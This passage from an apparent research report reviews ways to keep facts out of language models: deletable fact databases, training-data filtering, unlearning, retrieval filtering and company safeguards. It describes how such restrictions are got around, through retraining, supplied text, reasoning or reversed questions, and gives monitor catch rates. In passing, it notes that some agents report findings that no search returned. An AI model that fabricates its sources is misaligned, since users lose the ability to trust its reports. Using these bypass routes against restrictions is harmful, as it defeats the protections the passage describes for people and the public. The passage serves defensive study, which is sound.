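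The more flexible database may make deletion harder. It stores a separate entry each time a fact appears in the source text, so a fact that appears on 50 web pages could have 50 entries, each worded differently. The largest version holds about 2.2 billion entries. Feldman and colleagues repeated the TOFU test successfully, but the test uses invented authors who do not appear on other web pages, so it does not show whether deletion works for a fact with many entries.

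### The deletion audit

Raeesi and Roed examined deletion far more closely, using the 382-million-parameter LMLM that Zhao and colleagues had released. Besides its original database, they built 12 small ones, each with up to a few hundred facts. These covered countries, politicians and sports, with four versions of each:

- Base holds each fact once.
- Alias holds each fact only under alternative names.
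- Collision adds entries about the same subject with different answers, such as New York City as the largest city in the United States.
- Noise adds entries about related subjects with the same answer, such as Washington, D.C. as the seat of the United States government.

They asked about each fact in six ways, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, and a question that followed several worked examples. For each test, they deleted the fact under all its known names and compared the model's answers before deletion, after deletion with retrieval on, and after deletion with retrieval off. This gave 12,228 sets of three answers, covering at most 2,038 different facts because each fact appeared in all six forms.

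The table shows the share of exactly correct answers. The last column counts a fact if the model answered correctly after the deletion, either with or without retrieval.

| Database | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

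With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11 per cent of tests, or about 14 times. Nearly all the correct answers given after deletion therefore depended on retrieval. Raeesi and Roed logged what each search returned, and the deleted facts were not among the results.

The answers came from neighbouring entries. The database matches entries by meaning, so when the entry for the capital of the United States is deleted, the closest remaining match may be the entry for the country's seat of government. The model copies that entry's value and still answers "Washington, D.C." In the Collision version, the closest match may instead be the entry for the country's largest city, and the model wrongly answers "New York City".

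A setting in the audit made this more likely. The database normally rejects a match whose similarity score is below 0.6, but Raeesi and Roed had it return the closest entry even when none reached that score. After a deletion, the model therefore always received a value to copy. Enforcing the minimum score would probably reduce the number of answers that survive deletion, but some neighbouring entries may score above 0.6. Raeesi and Roed leave this test to future work.

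The share of answers that survived depended much less on the question's wording than on the database. Averaged over the databases, it ranged from 6.1 to 9.9 per cent across wordings.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The results behind these averages vary widely by subject. In the Noise database about countries, the model recovered between 23 and 46 per cent of deleted facts through retrieval, depending on the form of the question. In the one about politicians it recovered none, but it had also answered almost nothing correctly before the deletion. Leaving out the politicians database raises the average for Noise from 13.6 to about 21 per cent. Accuracy before the deletion was similarly low for two of the sports databases, and the cause is unclear.

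Accuracy before deletion was also modest, averaging less than 50 per cent across the subjects with every version of the database, though it was higher for countries. A fact that the model could not retrieve before deletion cannot survive it, so a more accurate system might retain more. The result for the original database is still encouraging, because accuracy fell from about 46 per cent to under 1 per cent, but those figures come from only 100 facts in a database of 54.6 million.

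The 0.11 per cent leakage rate is probably too low, because it counts only exact matches. The audit's detailed results also give the share of the answer's words that appear anywhere in the model's output. With retrieval off, this share averages about 4 per cent across all the tests and reaches 18 per cent on sentence continuation with the Base database about countries. Some of this overlap is chance, but some probably comes from correct answers inside longer sentences, which exact matching marks as wrong.

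The same model also completed 38.5 per cent of the T-REx statements without its database, though that test is more lenient because it accepts the right word anywhere in the first five. The method of switching retrieval off may also matter. In the audit, a lookup with retrieval off returned "unknown", and a model trained to copy whatever a lookup returns may then give no answer even if it could have guessed one. This helps an operator who wants to withhold a fact, but it means the audit measures what the model states more than what its weights contain.

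Raeesi and Roed conclude that in this kind of system, forgetting depends mainly on whoever manages the database. They suggest deleting every entry that is similar enough to the target, or storing each fact once and pointing all its alternative names to that record. Deleting by similarity could also remove harmless facts, as it did when Ohrimenko tried it on stored conversations.

### Leaving a subject out of the training text

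A developer who wants to keep a whole subject out of a model's weights can remove documents about it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tested them on a public set of questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but isn't itself dangerous.

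Their filter begins with a list of technical terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total, stay in the training text. A small language model can then read the other documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms.

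When tested without answer options to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biological questions, but they showed no loss of ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on papers about the filtered subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

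A filtered model can still use the information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A further method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further on the subject and given the abstract.

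This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download and connect to a search tool, but it can be an advantage for an operator who controls retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the filtered knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. Other users would get a model that wasn't trained on those documents and couldn't retrieve them.

Filtering is much less suitable for individual erasure requests. The developer has to choose what to filter before training, but people usually ask for erasure after the model is in use. Each request would then mean retraining the model without any document that mentions that person.

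### Removing facts after training

Unlearning methods try to change a trained model's weights so that it no longer knows certain facts, but many early methods only made the facts harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024) showed this for Llama 3 8B in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They had the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth.

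Learning when one event happened should not help a model guess the year of another. If the knowledge had really gone, retraining on some facts would not have restored the others. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

using only the held-out facts. For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method they tried. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses push this figure up somewhat, but most of the information must still have been in the weights.

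Circuit breaking has a similar weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues further trained their circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text that was not specifically about biology, the protection quickly wore off. The filtered models were unaffected, as expected if they had never learned the material.

The more recent *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looks at unlearned facts that a model can still deduce. It gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. A model that has unlearned this may still know that Arthur is the father of both and Molly the mother of both, and could deduce the deleted fact from either parent. Unlearning that Arthur is Ron's father and that Molly is his mother would prevent both deductions while keeping the model's knowledge of Ginny's parents.

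Their method searches the model's knowledge for such chains, then chooses the set of facts whose removal would break all of them with the lowest total penalty. A fact's penalty is higher if the model is more confident of it. This problem resembles the one *MemCut* posed for stored conversations, except that the supporting evidence is in the weights. They tested the method on 100 facts from the novels, with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives results for one of five unlearning methods. The first score for each model is 1 if at least one link in every chain is broken. The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

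| What the model unlearned | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| The targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| The targets and selected supporting facts | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing only selected supporting facts worked well for Qwen but left many chains intact in Gemma. Removing all the supporting facts did far more damage, and with two of the other methods, Gemma's scores for nearby facts and reasoning both fell to zero.

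The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains across all five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have found fewer of the chains leading to the added facts. This problem would be much larger for a company with thousands of erasure requests. The scores also come from multiple-choice answers, without the kind of retraining Deeb and Roger used, so they do not establish whether the facts are gone or only hidden.

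### Costs and scale

Setting up a model whose facts can be deleted from a database takes a lot of work, because someone has to mark the facts in the entire training text and train the model from scratch. An LMLM writes out its queries, which slows both training and answering. Co-LMLM avoids writing them out, but it needs a much larger index, and it is unclear how to keep that index working if later training changes the model's internal states. The datastore in Min and colleagues' design also slows the model considerably, and enlarging it improves predictions but adds more delay. Once the system is built, each deletion takes little work, whereas unlearning requires further training and risks damaging the model each time.

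None of these studies tested a frontier model. The datastore model had 1.3 billion parameters, the two kinds of LMLM had at most 382 million in their main experiments, and the model in the filtering study had 6.9 billion. The unlearning experiments used the largest models, Qwen and Gemma, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Both LMLM teams describe their experiments as modest in scale.

The results might differ for larger models. The LMLMs did about as well as ordinary models on general language tests, but models this small are poor at complex reasoning, so it is unknown whether a large model would reason worse without facts in its weights. A large model would also be better at deducing a deleted fact from the remaining entries. The audit covered only facts that the model could look up in one step, so it does not show how often this would happen.

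Filtering is the approach closest to commercial use. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful material from their training text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

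## What can retrieval filtering restrict, and what can it not?

Filtering can keep a fact from users if the model never learned it and no other document reveals it. Facts in a company's private files often come close to meeting both conditions, while well-known public facts usually meet neither. Withholding documents can make the results of detailed technical work worse without making the work impossible.

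### A simple model of what remains

Suppose an operator filters out the documents that state a set of restricted facts. The share of those facts that the system still discloses is

residual disclosure = k × m + s

where k is the share of the facts that the model's weights hold, m is the chance that the model states a fact it holds once the source is gone, and s is the share recovered from surviving documents and not already stated from memory.

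In the earlier invented test of 100 facts, the system answered 21 questions correctly after the deletion. The 12 that it also answered with retrieval off count towards k × m, and the other 9 towards s. Raeesi and Roed's comparison can therefore estimate both parts of the formula, but it cannot separate k from m, because a model that fails to answer may lack the fact or hold it without stating it. The formula also ignores lucky guesses.

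The two parts affect each other. If the model states fewer facts from memory, surviving documents have more left to reveal. Let r be the chance that they supply a fact the model has not stated from memory. Then

s = r × (1 − km).

The table applies this to two invented cases, a private company archive and a set of well-known public facts. In both, m is 80 per cent and r is 10 per cent, so only k differs. Each row after the first adds one safeguard to the filter.

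| Safeguard added (invented figures) | What it changes | Private archive, k = 2% | Public facts, k = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Remove more copies and clues | r falls to 2% | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Make the model abstain more often | m falls to 40% | 10.7% | 44.2% |
| Keep most of the facts out of the weights | k falls by nine-tenths | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Check answers before users see them | Blocks 80% of disclosures | 2.3% | 15.7% |

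If both systems disclosed 90 per cent of the facts before filtering, the filter alone would prevent most disclosures from the archive but few disclosures of public facts. The archive's operator should then look for more copies, but doing the same for the public facts would be almost useless. In practice the public case would probably be worse than in the table, because well-known facts appear in more documents and r would be higher.

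Refusal messages, instructions and abstention training all lower m. Removing a subject from the training text or building a limited memory model lowers k. Unlearning is harder to classify, because a method that only hides a fact lowers m but not k.

### How much the weights hold

The 95 per cent figure for public facts is realistic for the best models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where Oasis played their first show, and measured something close to k and m separately.

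To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the passage leading up to the fact (about 116 words on average) and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. They then removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis first played, and which band first played there). A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more often than not over eight attempts.

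GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when answering directly, but only 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed fifth. Multiplying these shares by its recall rates gives a km of about 60 per cent for the less popular facts and 84 per cent for the popular ones, or about 79 and 95 per cent with reasoning.

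A restriction that relies on the model's poor recall is therefore easy to get around. A user can switch on reasoning, supply some of the original text, or ask the question the other way round. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it held when questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74 per cent when they reversed it. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models, so someone who suspects a few answers may be able to get the model to confirm the right one.

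Smaller models hold fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither held nor worked out fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. An operator could choose a small model to lower k, but would also lose much of a larger model's ability at other tasks.

These figures are for facts on Wikipedia, and even its least-read pages are more public than most company files. The tests also encouraged direct answers and included no failed searches, so they overstate m for a system that abstains when it has no documents. An instruction to answer only with support sharply reduced what Opus 5.5 disclosed from memory.

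### Withholding detailed procedures

Most tests of withheld documents ask for short facts, but an operator may want to restrict a long procedure that a user has to carry out correctly. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a physics laboratory. The team built an AI agent that measures small electronic devices at very low temperatures, using a knowledge base compiled from the laboratory's notebooks and published research. The knowledge base held 29 measurement recipes, totalling about 45,000 words, along with worked examples, 13 papers and models of the relevant physics.

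The task was to determine how the four carbon sheets in a graphene device were stacked. An expert had already concluded that the pattern was ABAB, but kept this from the agent and its operator until after the agent's first session on the device. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 each measured the device with the full knowledge base and again with only its software tools. Both conditions also included the equipment's descriptions and safety limits.

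The expert graded the claims that each session made, from 0 for wrong to 1 for correct. The overall score counts final conclusions double.

| Session | Conclusion | Overall score | Score for interpreting data | Active hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, full knowledge base | ABAB | 0.774 | 0.68 | 12.9 |
| Fable 5, full, repeated | ABAB | 0.853 | 0.91 | 14.4 |
| Opus 5, full knowledge base | ABAB, less confident | 0.801 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
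| Fable 5, tools only | ABAB | 0.543 | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| Opus 5, tools only | ABCA | 0.679 | 0.58 | 4.1 |

With only the tools, both models still planned reasonable measurements, but they collected too little data and misread more of it. Opus reached the wrong answer partly because it misinterpreted a peak in the electrical resistance. Fable named the right pattern, but the expert judged two of its four lines of evidence wrong.

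The knowledge base also lacked an explanation of the resistance peaks, and the models misread them at first in every session on this device. But its recipes included guidance on which measurements to rely on, and that guidance kept the mistake out of the models' conclusions about the stacking. The missing documents therefore mattered partly because they contained rules for judging evidence, and a search for restricted facts might miss such rules.

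Each model had only one tools-only session, so chance may explain some of the difference. The expert had also helped write the recipes, although he graded the claims without knowing which session each came from. A second expert graded a sample of the claims. By his grades too, every session with the full knowledge base scored higher than both tools-only sessions, but the narrowest margin was 0.002.

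A larger experiment used no laboratory time. In 300 offline replays, six models received the records of an earlier session and had to design its central measurement but not carry it out. Of the replays, 239 produced a design that the researchers could score. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the chance that the measurement would distinguish the possible patterns. Any design needing more than eight hours scored zero.

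Access to the full knowledge base raised the average score by 0.43. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.18 for Opus 5.5 to 0.72 for Fable 5.1 and 0.81 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.46 with a time limit but only 0.06 without one, so it mainly needed more time when documents were missing. The replays began after some preliminary measurements that the full knowledge base had prompted, so the difference could be larger in a complete session.

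Although average quality fell, the models could still produce good designs. Of the 120 designs they made with only the tools, 21 spaced the measurements as the withheld recipe recommends. Those 21 scored 0.97 on average, as high as designs made with the full knowledge base. A user who can request many designs and recognise a good one would therefore lose less than the averages suggest.

A short hint can also make up for missing guidance. In a separate test, an agent running on Opus 4.8 concluded that a device did not superconduct after searching only part of the possible range. The operator sent one message pointing this out, and the agent found the superconducting region. A restriction on procedures is therefore likely to hinder a beginner more than someone who already knows the field.

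### Results by kind of information

The table combines these results with those from the earlier experiments. Its entries apply to a strong current model whose operator filters documents but adds no other safeguard.

| Kind of information | What filtering achieves | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public and common | Little, because the model usually holds the fact and often states it | Strong: closed-book tests and tests with deleted evidence agree |
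| Public but rare | Fewer correct answers, often with wrong ones in their place; reasoning recovers some facts | Moderate: most tests use Wikipedia or specialist questions |
| Private | Most of the restriction, if the operator also finds the copies and clues | Limited: the tests of clues use invented people and conversations |
| Later than the knowledge cut-off | Nearly all of the restriction, until search leaks the fact or a newer model learns it | Strong for models' lack of knowledge and for leaks in date filters |
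| Long exact text | Stops copying from the filtered document, but not from memory | Moderate: tests cover retrieved and memorised text separately |
| Detailed procedure | Worse and sometimes slower work, with the ability partly intact | Weak: one laboratory study with few live sessions |

The main audits of deletion used public facts, so the evidence on private information is weaker than the importance of the subject warrants. Chandradevan and colleagues used Wikipedia questions, and they caution that both agents and the programs that detect failed searches may respond differently to questions about private data.

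Information can also move from one row to another as newspapers report it and newer models train on the reports. The same filter could then achieve very little, even if it worked at the start.

### Arguments for filtering

An operator can quickly filter out documents they have already identified, because filtering changes only what the search returns. Finding the remaining copies and clues can take much longer.

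Retrieval filtering is also easy to reverse. If a complaint proves unfounded, the operator can lift the filter, whereas restoring a fact after unlearning would require further training. But a faulty update to the filter could expose the text again. An operator who will never need the document can filter it immediately and delete it later.

A filter can also log every document it suppresses. An auditor can inspect the log, and the system can use it to tell an agent that its search has lost results. In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, deletion changed the results of 76 to 92 per cent of searches on questions whose evidence was missing, so such notices would have covered most of those searches. But the log does not show which answers came from the model's memory, so an auditor has to examine the answers as well.

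A retrieval filter can show a private file to its author and hide it from a colleague. A company that trains a shared model on its files gives up some of this control, because every user gets the same weights. Filters work on whole documents rather than individual facts, so hiding a record also hides any harmless information in it. Storing sensitive facts in separate records would reduce this problem.

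### Arguments against filtering

The most serious risk is that an operator may see that no forbidden document reaches the model and wrongly conclude that users can no longer learn what it said. The filter's log doesn't prove this, though filtering can still be worthwhile. The operator can estimate how many of the answers the model already knows by testing it with retrieval off, and then test the complete system. If the model knows almost none of them, the remaining work is mainly to find copies of the forbidden material.

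Filtering can also leave users with answers they cannot check. In Tavakoli and Sanderson's audit, citations became much rarer after removal. An answer from memory may be correct, but it does not point the reader to evidence or credit a publisher. An operator could block every answer without a citation, but this would also block harmless correct answers. Even then, a separate program would have to compare each answer with the retrieved text, because agents such as Search-R1 sometimes report findings that no search returned.

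Another objection is that the system may give a false answer when it should abstain. This can harm the person the restriction is meant to protect, for example if the system withholds someone's real conviction but invents another. How well an explicit refusal from the search tool prevents false answers depends on the model. With Qwen3-32B, the refusal reduced wrong answers on the Natural Questions set from 69.6 to 0.4 per cent and correct answers from memory from 5.8 per cent to zero. With Opus 5.5, wrong answers fell only from 52.9 to 46.3 per cent.

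When a tool has to guess whether a search failed, it can wrongly refuse one that succeeded. Chandradevan and colleagues found that a strict language-model judge wrongly refused at least one search on 16 to 58 per cent of answerable questions, depending on the agent. Less strict detectors did so on 1 to 23 per cent, but missed more of the failed searches. A deliberate filter avoids much of this guesswork.

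Errors are also more likely if the operator removes an accurate source but leaves pages that repeat a false version. Yang and colleagues found that false copies can hide a true source even without a filter. Their agents reached the original source in 53 to 72 per cent of runs with one planted copy, but in only 20 to 31 per cent with eight. With eight, the copies filled the top results and the agents often stopped searching early. Before removing a source, an operator should check what the search will return in its place.

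### What AI companies report

AI companies restrict search on some hazardous or private subjects. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that browses the web, states that the company keeps the agent away from some websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a blocklist introduced to help protect personal information. In describing these restrictions, neither card reports a measured effect for the restriction alone.

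OpenAI used 255 prompts to test whether deep research complies with the company's personal-data policy. The test results reflect the combined effects of the blocklist and the model's refusal training. OpenAI also recognises that harmless details from several websites can add up to an unexpectedly full picture of someone's life. This raises s in the formula, and blocking a few sites would not necessarily prevent it.

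The agent's system card includes a small test of how much literature search can add. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, chose ten expert biology questions that depended mainly on comprehensive searching, some of which needed information from a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. This suggests that search matters most for rare published knowledge. But the test compares two different systems, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed, so it does not measure the effect of restricting search.

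OpenAI also describes safeguards that do not depend on the source of the information. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added monitors that scan users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers. Checking the final answer can stop a fact the agent recalled from memory, which blocking a website cannot do. A fast first monitor identifies content about biology, and a slower one classifies that content as hazardous or not. In testing, the first caught 96 per cent of biology content. The second caught 84 per cent of hazardous content in a deliberately difficult set, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was not hazardous.

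OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of harmful requests and of attempts to bypass the model's training. OpenAI ran these tests mainly without its system-level safeguards, to examine the model's own behavior. The results help estimate what the model would disclose if an outer safeguard failed, but they cannot show how much a restriction on search contributes. OpenAI also filtered the training data to reduce personal information, which should lower k for private individuals.

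According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are not meant to prevent people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent, although they may sometimes do so. Anthropic concentrates on making the safeguards harder to bypass and on detecting successful bypasses. Filtering a model's search results would do very little to restrict access to a formula that is already in many public documents.
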